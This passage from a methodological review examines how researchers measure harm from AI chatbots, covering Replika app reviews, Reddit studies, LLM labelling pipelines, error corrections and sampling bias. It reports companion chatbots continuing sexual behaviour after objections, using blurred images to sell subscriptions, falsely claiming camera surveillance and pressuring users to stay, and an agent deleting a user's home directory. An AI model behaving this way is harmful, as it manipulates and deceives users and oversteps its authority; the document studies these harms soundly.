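The other reviews are more informative. The most common specific complaint, in 177 reviews, was that Replika continued its sexual behaviour after the user objected. Another 106 described unwanted photos or requests for photos. In 85, the app's controls had failed. For example, one user had chosen "brother" as the relationship to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. In 79, the sexual behaviour began unusually early, sometimes within minutes. In 21, the reviewers said they were minors, including one at elementary school.

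The 93 reviews that describe sexual or romantic messages followed by a request for money are the most important for studying manipulation. Typically, Replika sent a blurred picture that looked like a nude or underwear photo, and the app then offered a subscription to reveal it. One reviewer received such an offer in the seventh message, supposedly because Replika had missed them. These reviewers noticed the tactic because it was crude, and a subtler approach would have drawn fewer complaints even if it sold as many subscriptions.

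The evidence for this behaviour is strong, although no single review proves it. A payment screen is part of the app, so it should look much the same to everyone who reaches it, unlike a one-off reply from a language model. Many reviewers describe the same sequence, and the Reddit user who complained about blurred messages describes a similar one.

The company's intent is harder to establish. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that Luka knew how people would use Replika, citing advertisements that promoted flirting and provocative selfies. However, the advertisements ran in the summer of 2024, and the reviews end in October 2023. The advertisements show that Luka was selling sexual attention in 2024, but not what it was promoting when users wrote the complaints.

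Some reviewers believed that Replika was watching them through the camera, because the chatbot had told them so. Others concluded that real people were typing the replies. Namvarpour and colleagues think the chatbot probably made these claims up. If so, the reviews are evidence that the chatbot made frightening false claims, and a coder would be wrong to record the reviews as surveillance by Luka.

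The monthly share of Replika's reviews that complained of harassment peaked at 2.97%. The paper dates this peak to December 2023, which must be an error because the data end two months earlier. The correct date is probably December 2022, when, according to the paper's timeline, Replika began to offer erotic selfies from male avatars.

### Reviews of other AI apps

Reviews of AI apps in general contain much less about manipulation or harassment. AlMulla and colleagues started with more than four million Google Play reviews. They removed those written before an app had generative AI, those of three words or fewer, and those that a model classified as uninformative. They then used a model to assign each remaining review one topic. Reviews about AI features averaged 4.2 stars, compared with 2.8 for reviews about everything else, such as prices and crashes.

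Emotional connection was a small topic, but its size is uncertain because one table lists 6,446 Google Play reviews and another lists 25,142. AlMulla and colleagues read about 95 reviews per topic and found that 6% of those on emotional connection, or about six reviews, raised concerns about unhealthy use, such as addiction or isolation. In Apple's store, reviews on the same topic averaged 3.8 stars, compared with 4.7 on Google Play, and more often mentioned addiction or damage to mental health. A study of one store can therefore give a misleading picture of the other.

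The study probably does not include Replika. Namvarpour and colleagues report that the stores list Replika under health and fitness, a category that AlMulla and colleagues dropped because it had only 729 informative reviews, far fewer than Replika alone would have supplied. The million reviews therefore offer little reassurance about companion chatbots. When users of the apps in the study complained about moderation, they objected much more often that filters had blocked something harmless (29%) than that inappropriate content had got through (6%).

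In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviews about money and access were the most often negative. A sentiment model rated 91% of reviews about advertising as negative, along with 89% of those about signing in and 73% of those about subscriptions. But these topics made up only 0.4%, 3.3% and 2.3% of all reviews, and together they account for roughly 850 of about 6,450 negative reviews, or 13%. The largest topic was general praise, at 17.2% of all reviews, even though the team had discarded reviews of fewer than ten words, many of which were brief compliments.

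None of the 20 largest topics that Hossain and colleagues list is about manipulation or harassment, but this is weak evidence that users had no such experiences. Their program grouped reviews by similar wording and needed at least 30 to form a topic. It was good at finding complaints about accounts because people use the same few words for them. When human coders identified trust or privacy as a review's main subject, its labels never matched theirs. Manipulation is just as abstract, and few people would describe it in the same words.

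### The same product in two places

Replika is the one product for which there are large collections of both screenshots and reviews, and they cover nearly the same years.

| | Screenshots on r/replika | Reviews on Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Mostly people interested enough to join a forum | Anyone who installed the app, including people who left within minutes |
| The chatbot's words | Visible, but cropped | Remembered, usually in a phrase |
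| Sexual misconduct or harassment | 1,678 of 35,390 excerpts (4.7%) | 800 of 154,315 reviews (0.5%) |
| Sales tactics | Requests for gifts and prompts to subscribe | Flirting or a blurred picture, then a prompt to subscribe |
| Main gap | Users who left without posting | What happened before and after the incident |

The two percentages do not show that harassment was nine times as common on Reddit. People post screenshots because they find something in them striking, whereas many reviews only praise the app. The categories also differ, since Zhang and colleagues include some sexual content that the user did not object to.

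The sources differ most in what users wanted from Replika. Many reviewers on Google Play had hoped for a friend or a substitute for therapy, and complained that the app was too sexual. The members of r/replika in the study by Henriksen and colleagues often complained that Luka had made it less sexual, and some called this censorship. A regulator might ban the sexual content after reading only the reviews, or conclude that restricting it was the main harm after reading only the forum.

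The screenshots are better evidence of subtle behaviour than the reviews. They show Replika expressing jealousy when users talk about other people, or promising to do anything to make a user stay. Few reviewers would remember such a line or think it worth a complaint. Researchers have since tested for this kind of pressure by saying goodbye to companion apps. The reviews are more useful for studying how the app treated newcomers, who had no attachment to Replika and no reason to defend it.

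Researchers could learn more by combining the app reviews with the r/replika images. Reviews about unwanted photos were especially common for version 10.5 of the app and in the months before February 2023. Someone with access to the images could look for blurred pictures from the same months and check whether a payment prompt follows, how soon it appears, and whether the user had said anything romantic first.

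## Classifying posts with language models and checking the results

When a language model sorts millions of posts, people can check only a sample of its labels, and the sample is often too small to support the published counts. In the study by Rowe and colleagues, a single missed post in a sample of 100 changes the estimate of how many posts the filter missed from zero to about 100,000.

### From seed posts to a taxonomy

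Rowe and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite for all the reading and labelling. Their pipeline had six steps:

1. Seed labels: the researchers labelled 124 posts from 90 subreddits by hand, about half of them describing harm from AI, and used the hard cases to settle their definition.
2. Filter: they wrote a prompt that applied the definition, tested it on 310 more hand-labelled posts and corrected its mistakes. For example, they added a rule to exclude general complaints about account access. The final prompt flagged 575,000 of the 5.7 million posts.
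3. Codebook: for each flagged post, the model recorded who was harmed, who was using the AI, why the author was posting, how serious the author thought the harm was, what kind of data was involved and which AI capability was to blame.
4. Summaries: the model described the harm in two or three sentences.
5. Taxonomy: the model broke the summaries down into 1.6 million short concepts, such as "API token leaks", and merged them in batches of 200 until 43,000 remained. The researchers then gave it the 20,000 most common and told it to arrange them in two levels. This produced 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
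6. Assignment: the model read each full post again and gave it every label that clearly applied.

The whole run cost $3,515, so a team could afford to repeat it every month. But the fifth step works against the study's main aim of spotting new harms early, because new harms start out rare and the researchers dropped the 23,000 rarest concepts before building the taxonomy.

Four of the five authors work at Google, and Rowe did the research there as a student. They used a Google model to decide which complaints about AI products, including Google's own, counted as harm. Nothing in the paper suggests that the model favoured Google. However, other developers, including OpenAI and Character.AI, made the product changes that the paper links to surges in complaints, and many of the published examples hide the product's name. A table of harms by company would let readers check for bias.

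### What the taxonomy found

User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, followed by AI hallucinations and other inaccuracies (16%) and psychological distress (14%). A post can have several labels, so one about losing a day's work to a chatbot's mistake may also be labeled as frustration. But 99,458 posts are labeled as minor annoyances, so the total of 575,000 is not a count of serious harm.

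Half of the 82,024 posts about psychological distress express anxiety about AI itself, such as fear of losing a career to it. Addiction and dependence account for 19,100, grief over a lost or altered companion for 8,477, and severe crises, including self-harm, for 5,393. None of the 47 subcategories specifically covers chatbots that harass or manipulate users, although Zhang and colleagues found such behaviour in thousands of Replika screenshots. Complaints about it may have been too rare among the 575,000 posts to get their own subcategory. A team interested in companion chatbots should therefore not rely on a general taxonomy.

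Rowe and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert catalogue with 24 types of risk. They judged that their taxonomy fully covered 13 of these types, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some posts raised these three subjects, but too few to form a category. This is unsurprising, because over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person who wrote them, and hardly anyone can trace a change in the balance of power to a particular chatbot.

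The Reddit taxonomy also contains detail that the expert catalogue lacks. It has separate entries for unfair pay algorithms in gig work and for grief over discontinued companions, and it divides privacy into four problems that need different remedies. For example, some users feared that deleted chats would leak, while others found that their opt-out from AI training had reset after an update.

The overlap between the two taxonomies is weaker confirmation than it looks. The researchers did not give the model an expert taxonomy, but its training data probably included several, so it may have sorted Reddit's complaints into categories from those taxonomies.

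Posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, many from workplaces, rose steadily over the 18 months. Posts about grief came in spikes, the largest in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently.

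The filter's mistakes probably did not create these spikes. If a filter misses the same fraction of relevant posts every week, a sudden rise will still show up. Slow trends are less certain because the filter may get better or worse at recognising complaints as people's vocabulary changes.

The study by Rowe and colleagues does not show how quickly their method would have detected the effects of product changes as they happened. They say these effects were visible in their data within days, but they ran the model in August 2026 and built the categories from all 18 months of posts. A team running the pipeline in August 2025 might have had no category for grief over a discontinued model.

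### How many posts the filter missed

To test the filter, two researchers judged 50 posts that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not. Rowe and colleagues report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. These figures imply that 35 of the flagged posts and one of the unflagged posts were about harm from AI (35/50 = 0.70 and 35/36 = 0.97).

The precision applies to the full collection, but the recall does not. The sample had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, whereas the collection had nine unflagged posts for every flagged one. Each unflagged post in the sample therefore has to represent nine times as many posts:

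| | Posts checked | About harm from AI | Posts in the collection | Estimated posts about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 35 (70%) | 574,761 | 402,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 1 (2%) | 5,179,744 | 104,000 |

Recall in the collection is then 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000), or about 0.80. This assumes that the model screened all 5.7 million posts, which is supported by the 5,754,505 model calls listed for this step in the paper's cost table.

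Even the 0.80 estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on one missed post. With no misses in the sample, the estimate would have been 1.00, and with three it would have been 0.56. One miss in 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 10.7%, or between about 2,600 and 550,000 missed posts. If the precision is right, recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.99. If the sample had been 1,000 unflagged posts with 20 misses, the range for recall would have narrowed to between 0.72 and 0.86.

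The researchers accepted false alarms to avoid missing unusual harms, and expected the taxonomy to filter out the false alarms later. At a precision of 0.70, about 172,000 of the flagged posts are false alarms. But only 21,629 posts ended up under "Other", so most of the false alarms probably received a harm label.

The study's other checks are hard to reconcile with this one. Two researchers compared 100 summaries with the original posts and found the summarized harm in the post 93% of the time. If 30% of flagged posts contain no harm from AI, that figure should be about 70% at most. The gap is too large to be chance, so the reviewers probably used a looser definition of harm when checking the summaries than when checking the filter. The number of posts about harm therefore depends heavily on how harm is defined.

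Other parts of the pipeline had even smaller tests. For the severity codes, the researchers checked eight posts and agreed on seven, yet Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0. This happens when one reviewer marks every label correct, because the agreement expected by chance is then also seven in eight. For the final assignment of categories, they checked 129 labels on 60 posts and judged 89.2% correct. They looked only at labels the model had assigned, so they could not tell how often it had missed a label that applied.

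### Correcting a count for the model's errors

A biased count can still be useful if the researchers know how biased it is. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Replika screenshots, human coders found harmful behaviour in 22.7% of 2,000 excerpts, but the figure for the whole collection, based mostly on GPT-4o's labels, is 29.3%. Chance cannot explain the difference, because a random sample of 2,000 should be accurate to within about two percentage points. If the human coders were right, the collection contains about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of 10,371.

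The standard correction comes from medicine, where it converts the share of people who test positive for a disease into the share who have it. It uses recall and specificity, which is the share of posts outside the category that the model correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. The model flags some posts correctly and others by mistake:

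flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Zhang and colleagues give a kappa of 0.66 between GPT-4o and the human coders, but not the recall or specificity. One can reconstruct approximate values by assuming that the kappa refers to harm versus no harm and that GPT-4o flagged 29.3% of the hand-coded excerpts too:

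| | People: harm | People: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flags the excerpt | 388 | 198 | 586 |
| GPT-4o does not flag it | 66 | 1,348 | 1,414 |
| Total | 454 | 1,546 | 2,000 |

Recall is 388/454, or 0.855, and specificity is 1,348/1,546, or 0.872. The corrected share is (0.293 + 0.872 − 1) / (0.855 + 0.872 − 1), or 0.227. This share matches the human figure only because of the assumption about the flagged share.

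The formula is more useful for excerpts that nobody has coded by hand. Suppose GPT-4o flagged 20% of excerpts one year and 40% the next. The corrected shares would be about 10% and 37%, so the share of excerpts describing harmful behaviour would have nearly quadrupled, while the share GPT-4o flagged only doubled.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect model overcounts when the true share is below a threshold and undercounts when it is above. With the reconstructed values for GPT-4o, the threshold is about 47%. Most harms are far rarer, so a model with this many false alarms will overcount them. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a specificity of 0.7 flags 30% of items, but the corrected share is zero because false alarms alone would produce that many flags.

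Even a good classifier has trouble with rare harms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same point. Its specificity was 0.968, meaning it wrongly flagged 3.2% of the pairs that made different points. If it had flagged fewer than 3.2% of all pairs, the correction would have returned zero. For rare harms, researchers should therefore read many of the flagged posts and remove the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 flagged excerpts per category, but they report only one overall kappa (0.75), so readers cannot tell which categories were unreliable.

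A model with low recall, by contrast, undercounts faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked conversations with AI agents for faults and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present. In one test it flagged nothing, a result that gave almost no information about how many faults there were. As a rough illustration, if such a model flagged 10% of conversations, the true share with faults could be 29% to 56%.

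The correction assumes that recall and specificity are the same in the hand-coded sample as in the rest of the collection, but a model that has learned the in-jokes of r/replika may make different mistakes on r/CharacterAI. The correction also magnifies uncertainty when the model is poor. If recall and specificity sum to 1.1, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected figure can then be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. It also examines how using the same error rates to correct two groups can reverse a comparison between them.

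### Combining human and model labels

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, takes the model's figure for the whole collection and adds the average difference between human and model labels (human minus model) in a hand-coded random sample. It does not require estimates of recall and specificity. People found 22.7% of the 2,000 excerpts harmful, and the model's figure for the whole collection was 29.3%. If GPT-4o had flagged 28% of the same 2,000 excerpts, the estimate for the collection would be 29.3 + (22.7 − 28), or 24%.

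*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased even if the model is biased, because researchers measure the bias on the human-labeled sample. They can also reduce the weight of the model's labels, and at a weight of zero the estimate uses only the human labels. A bad model therefore does little damage if the weight is well chosen.

GPT-4o's labels would make the estimate of the overall share more precise, but by much less than the same number of human labels would. With the reconstructed table and the best weight, the margin of error for the r/replika collection would fall from about 1.8 percentage points to 1.4. Having people code about 1,500 more excerpts would improve precision as much as adding the 33,390 excerpts that only GPT-4o coded.

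*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) is a general guide to the method. Other work aims to use human coders' time more efficiently:

- *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) proposes asking the model how confident it is and sending people more of the posts it is likely to get wrong. The calculation then gives each human label a weight that makes up for this uneven selection.
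- *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for working out, before coding begins, how many human labels a study needs.
- *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) concerns researchers who keep coding until the result is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if the results so far determine when coding stops, and the paper offers intervals that remain valid.

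The choice between the two corrections depends on where the hand-coded posts came from. Prediction-powered inference works well when they are a random sample of the collection being studied. Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased when they come from a different collection, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator remains valid as long as the model's recall and specificity are the same in both sets of posts. A team that hand-coded posts from 2025 and wants to estimate harm in 2026 may therefore do better with the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

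### Prompts that suggest the answer

These corrections treat the human labels as the truth. They cannot help if the human coders answered a leading question.

For *Frictionless Love*, the Nokia team had Llama 3.3 70B read each interaction between a user and an AI companion and complete the sentence "The post's author was harmed by the AI because the AI". The model could answer "none" if it found no harm, but the sentence presupposes that the author was harmed and that the AI caused it, which are two of the hardest claims to establish from a post. The team also told the model to look for "implicit or explicit" risks, although the paper describes the results as harms that users reported themselves.

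In one post, a user sends an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ends up blushing and unable to concentrate at work, which most readers would see as enjoying a flirtation. The model recorded both a benefit, because the chatbot lifted the user's mood, and a harm, because it "distracted them at work". A second prompt, about addiction, flagged two signs in the same post: the chatbot changed the user's mood and dominated their thoughts.

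The team extracted 10,852 harms and 11,245 benefits from 8,207 interactions this way. That is about 1.3 harms per interaction, even though many people in these communities post because they like their companions. The paper does not report how often the model's output was "none". The total is better read as a count of the downsides a model could generate when prompted than as a count of harms.

The team mainly wanted to know how harm varies with the role a companion plays. It identified ten roles, of which friend (36% of interactions) and romantic partner (31%) were the most common. Emotional distress was the most widespread type of harm. Soulmates and romantic partners most often dominated the user's thoughts (32% and 29% of interactions). Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

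The finding about coaches is surprising because the paper associates them with practical benefits such as personal growth. People may turn to a coach when their lives are already in disorder. The model may then have read a post about a failing career and recorded the failure as a result of using the chatbot. Findings about roles such as soulmate rest on few cases. Soulmates made up 1.76% of interactions, or about 144.

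The most common sign of addiction, changes in mood, is also a weak warning. The prompt defines it as using the companion to regulate emotions, including seeking comfort, and the team found that 73% of interactions involved support. Comfort can therefore count as both a benefit and a sign of addiction.

To check the harms the model identified, the team sampled 40 interactions, showed each to three annotators with the model's completed sentence, and asked whether the harm "caused by an AI companion" was correct. The reported accuracy was 0.93, or about 37 of 40, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 0.80 to 0.98. Accuracy for the signs of addiction was 0.80.

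The main problem, which a larger sample would not have fixed, is that the annotators were judging an answer they had already been shown, and "distracted them at work" is a defensible reading of the burrito post. A better test would be to show people only the post and ask whether the writer describes being hurt, and if so, by what. The team could also have run the same prompt on posts describing a pleasant evening with a friend. If the model found harm in most of those, the prompt would be causing it to report harms that the posts don't describe.

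Rowe and colleagues also showed reviewers the model's labels and asked whether they were correct. Their filter prompt was less leading because it had the model decide whether a post was about harm at all. But reviewers who see a label first tend to accept it in doubtful cases, so the study's precision of 0.70 may be too high.

### Topic modelling and its leftovers

Namvarpour and colleagues grouped their quotations using topic modelling, which avoids leading questions because researchers don't name any categories in advance. An OpenAI model first converted each quotation into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that quotations with similar meanings had similar numbers. A tool called BERTopic then compressed each list to five numbers, treated each dense cluster of quotations as a topic and listed the words that distinguished each topic from the others. This produced 62 topics, of which the researchers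 kept 53.

The 6,435 quotations outside any dense patch, 37.7% of the total, are called outliers. They may still be relevant, because a quotation can be an outlier if it mixes two subjects, uses unusual words or describes something few other people mentioned. The researchers looked at examples of outliers but left the group out of their themes, so the count for every theme is probably too low.

Namvarpour and colleagues required at least 35 quotations per topic, so a serious harm that appeared in only 20 could not have formed its own topic. Someone looking for rare harms should read a few hundred outliers, where such harms are most likely to appear.

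The Nokia team used a method that puts every harm into a group, which avoids outliers but forces odd cases into the nearest theme. With this method, as with methods that leave texts out, the number of topics depends on the settings. Namvarpour and colleagues tried 392 combinations of settings and narrowed them down using a score that partly penalised those with many outliers. The 53 topics are therefore one reasonable way to divide the material, and another team could have found 30 or 80.

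### When model coders lead to wrong conclusions

Most studies use their labels to compare groups, such as coaches with friends or one year with the next. A model that labels most posts correctly can still get such comparisons wrong if its mistakes are more common in one group than in the other.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks with human labels from 21 published social science studies and had 18 language models redo the labelling. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. Even with the best models, the conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time, counting differences that were invented, missed or reversed. With the smallest models, it was wrong half the time,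 hardly better than with random labels.

The error rate varied widely by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Accuracy on individual texts only weakly predicted whether the conclusion would be right. The best predictor was how close the result was to the threshold for statistical significance. Near that threshold, almost 70% of conclusions were wrong. Conclusions were no more reliable for tasks on which human coders agreed closely, so a high kappa between human coders does not show that a model can replace them.

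Researchers can usually get the result they want by choosing which model and prompt to use. With the 18 models and a handful of reworded prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference in 94% of cases where none existed, and could reverse a real difference in 68%. A careful researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most sensible results may get a false result the same way by accident.

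Human labels protected best against finding differences that don't exist. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate fell to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. However, a sample that small misses many real differences. Statistical corrections also controlled false positives, but some raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

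Today's models are much stronger than those in the test, so the error rates may now be lower. But the test included GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues used, and GPT-4o mini, which the Drexel group used to screen posts and extract quotations. None of the tasks involved chatbot users, and deciding whether someone is joking about addiction may be easier or harder than classifying a politician's ideology.

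Large differences are the least likely to disappear when the prompt changes. A surge in posts about grief in the week a company retires a model would probably remain, but the gap between coaches (25%) and friends (17%) in disruption to daily life might not. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts before they see any results, and report every combination they try. At the prices Rowe and colleagues paid for their filter, repeating an analysis of 10,000 posts with a second model would cost less than $5.

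## Judging who posts and who is missing

Even if a model labelled every post correctly, the labels would cover only the people who posted. Most people harmed by an AI system probably never write about it on a public forum. Relying on those who do can make a harm look more or less common than it is.

### Six steps between a harm and a dataset

In a study of one product's forum, a researcher can count a harmful experience only after it passes six steps, and each step excludes certain people.

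| Step | Who drops out |
|---|---|
| The person uses the product | People harmed by someone else's use of AI, such as the target of a faked nude picture |
| They notice the harm | People whom a chatbot has successfully manipulated, or whose delusion it supports |
| They have a Reddit account | Young children, most older adults, and people who use other sites |
| They choose to post | People who are too ill or ashamed, or who quit the product and moved on |
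| Moderators keep the post | People whose story breaks a rule of the community |
| They leave the post up | People who recovered, met hostile replies or feared that someone would recognise them |

A study that searches beyond product forums can find posts by some people who never used the product. Rowe and colleagues found posts by targets of faked sexual images, and by people who objected that medical professionals had entered their personal data into AI tools. But such a search still misses people who don't know what happened to them. If someone's colleague makes a fake nude picture of them and shows it only to friends, they can't post about it until somebody tells them.

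Reddit does not allow children under 13, so they appear mainly in their parents' posts. Around one in five posts on Reddit's largest parenting forum mention children's use of technology, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans now support than oppose all-day school cellphone bans*. That figure covers all technology, not just AI, and parents can report only what they see. The earlier comparison of teenagers' and parents' posts showed that parents rarely mention the emotional support teenagers get from AI companions.

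People who don't write in English can be missed at more than one step. Someone who writes in Portuguese may use a site other than Reddit, and a search for English phrases will miss anything they do post on Reddit. Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test their model in other languages, and they expect their taxonomy to underrepresent harm to people who don't speak English, as well as to women, older adults and marginalised groups.

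Illness can make people post less or more. Severe depression may leave someone without the energy to write, whereas someone in a manic episode may post ten times a day but describe a breakthrough instead of a harm. When a user dies, only friends or relatives can report what happened.

### Who uses Reddit

In 2025, 26% of US adults used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, a survey of 5,022 people. Use was highest among adults under 30 and higher among men than women. About 40% of college graduates used Reddit, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less.

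Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that at most about one in five Americans aged 13 to 17 ever used Reddit. Research on r/CharacterAI therefore misses roughly four in five US teenagers, however carefully it identifies those who post.

Even the overall share of adults who use Reddit is uncertain. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* puts it at 45%, based on a summer 2025 survey with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. The gap between this and Pew's figure is too large to be due to chance. Pew's figure is probably closer to the truth, because Pew sampled home addresses and let people answer by mail or phone, while Verasight recruited part of its panel online, which may favour heavy internet users.

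Reddit has about 450 million weekly users in 180 countries, and Rowe and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The members of a particular subreddit may not fit this description. For example, most members of a companion forum could be women even though more men than women use Reddit. The surveys also count people who only read Reddit and so leave no posts to study.

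### How posting rates change a percentage

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users and harms 2,000 of them, or 2%. If 5% of the harmed users post on a forum, 100 of them will post. If 0.5% of the other 98,000 users post, that adds 490 people. A researcher who reads every post will find that 100 of the 590 posters, or 17%, report harm.

The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of people with a property divided by the number without it:

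odds of harm among posters = odds of harm among all users × (posting rate of harmed users / posting rate of other users)

In the example, multiplying the true odds of 2/98 by the ratio of posting rates, 10, gives odds of 100/490, or about 0.204, among posters.

The researcher sees only the 17% and has to work backwards without knowing the ratio:

| Harmed users, compared with others, are | True share of users harmed if 17% of posters report harm |
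|---|---|
| 100 times as likely to post | 0.2% |
| 10 times as likely | 2% |
| Equally likely | 17% |
| One fifth as likely | 50% |

A forum percentage alone doesn't show whether the true rate of harm is higher or lower. Forums may exaggerate harm from billing errors, because unhappy customers complain, but this is less clear for a habit that embarrasses the user or distress that makes writing difficult. If 17% of posters reported harm, but harmed users were a fifth as likely to post as everyone else, the app would have harmed about half of its users.

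Each of the six steps contributes to the ratio. Harmed users might be ten times as likely to write a post, but half as likely to get it past the moderators and half as likely to leave it up. The ratio would then be 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5, so if 2% of users were harmed, they would make up about 5% of posters. Some of them might not mention the harm and post only a picture of their companion, in which case fewer than 5% of posters would report harm.

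Comparisons over time are somewhat safer than single percentages. If the ratio of harmed users' posting rate to unharmed users' posting rate stays the same, it cancels out, so if the odds of harm double among posters, the true odds have doubled too. But the ratio may change. A widely read news story about chatbot addiction could persuade people to describe a problem they had had for a year.

### A supportive community and two communities about harm

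Two studies of similar-sized communities show how much the choice of subreddit affects the result. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people share their relationships with AI partners. Zhu and colleagues studied r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, where people warn about AI or try to stop using it.

| | r/MyBoyfriendIsAI | r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction |
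|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 27,000 | More than 26,500 in total |
| Posts | 1,506, the top-ranked ones | 2,428 collected; 1,185 in the table of themes |
| Labels | Often several per post | One theme per post |
| Benefits | Clear net benefit 25.4%; less loneliness 12.2%; better mental health 6.2% | No category |
| Harms | Clear net harm 3.0%; dependence or addiction 9.5%; confusion about reality 4.6%; avoiding real relationships 4.3%; suicidal thoughts 1.7% | Self-regulation difficulties 38.6%, including addiction and dependency 14.9% and relapse and recovery 12.9% |

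For a study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a team at the MIT Media Lab collected posts from December 2024 to August 2025 through Reddit's official interface, which returned only the top-ranked ones. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to apply 19 classifiers to each post, covering subjects such as the stage of the relationship and its effect on the user's life. To check the labels, they had GPT-5-nano repeat the task, and the two models agreed only moderately.

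The members' accounts were mostly warm. Some said a companion had helped them stop drinking or get through a crisis. More people had started a relationship unintentionally while using AI for something else (10.2% of posts) than had sought one (6.5%). ChatGPT was the most common partner, at 36.7%, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, which has its own subreddit.

The paper's most misleading figure is that 71.0% of posts mention no harm. In one place it says that 71.0% "report no negative effects", which could be read as meaning that those users were unharmed. Pictures of users with their companions are the largest theme, at about 20% of posts. A portrait with a cheerful caption counts towards the 71.0% even if its author is losing sleep or friends. The paper similarly describes 72.1% of users as single, but this figure includes everyone who did not mention a partner.

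Only 30.7% of the posts address the overall effect on the user's life. Of those, about 83% describe a clear benefit and 10% a clear harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias affects this result, because the community welcomes positive stories and people with bad experiences may have left. Only 1.9% of posts warn others about risks.

Distress over changes to AI models and the loss of a companion was common even here. About 17% of posts concern these events, and some members described them as a bereavement. This complaint fits the community because the people making it blame the company and take the relationship seriously. Someone who concluded that the relationship had been a mistake would have less reason to post there, and would probably get fewer upvotes. A community's values therefore affect which harms appear in its posts, as well as how many.

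Zhu and colleagues' results have the opposite bias. People join r/ChatbotAddiction because they already think they have a problem, so those who enjoy a companion without trouble have little reason to visit. The coding scheme adds to this bias because none of its 14 themes covers benefits. The paper's example of the addiction and dependency theme includes the phrase "it felt comforting", which the MIT team's classifiers might well have recorded as a benefit.

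The largest group's share of the posts is also in doubt. Zhu and colleagues say that they analysed 2,428 posts, but the counts in their table add up to 1,185, and they do not account for the rest. The headline figure of 38.6% is the 457 posts about self-regulation divided by the smaller total. If the missing posts fitted none of the themes, the figure should be 18.8%.

Both studies may be right about the communities they examined. The same person could appear in both, first announcing an engagement to a chatbot and months later asking for help to quit. But someone who read only the MIT study might think that benefits outnumber harms by more than eight to one, and someone who read only Zhu and colleagues might never learn that users report benefits at all.

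### Rules, role-play and repeat posters

Some moderation rules remove evidence of harm. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI admits only adults and bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, because the moderators find that it derails conversations. The ban is reasonable for a support group, but a user who believes a chatbot is conscious and trapped on a company's servers would break it by saying so. The figure of 4.6% for posts that show confusion about reality covers only posts that remained after moderation, so it may be too low.

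Some members leave altogether. People on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that harassment by outsiders was driving others away. Bans and private settings can remove a whole community at once, as with the subreddits that Thomas and colleagues had to drop.

Fiction is harder to handle than jokes, because many users of companion chatbots mix it with real feeling. One member proposed to a chatbot, which refused, saying a relationship between a human and an AI could never work, and then relented after a period of courtship. The refusal may have hurt, or it may have been an enjoyable twist in a story the user was helping to write. The MIT team's model labelled 7.5% of posts as conscious role-play and 42.2% as showing a strong suspension of disbelief, so many posts could easily be misread.

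Ten prolific members can distort a percentage, even if everything they write is sincere. If each of them writes 20 posts about losing a companion, and 200 other people each write one post about something else, half of the posts are about loss, but they come from fewer than 5% of the people who posted. People citing the paper can then easily misreport the figure as half of the users.

### Posts written by AI

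Chatbot users can have the chatbot write their posts, and some do so openly. New members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI sometimes have their AI companion write its own introduction, although the subreddit's rules require posts outside designated threads to be at least 95% human-written. A coder who misses the change of author will record the chatbot's description of the relationship as the user's testimony.

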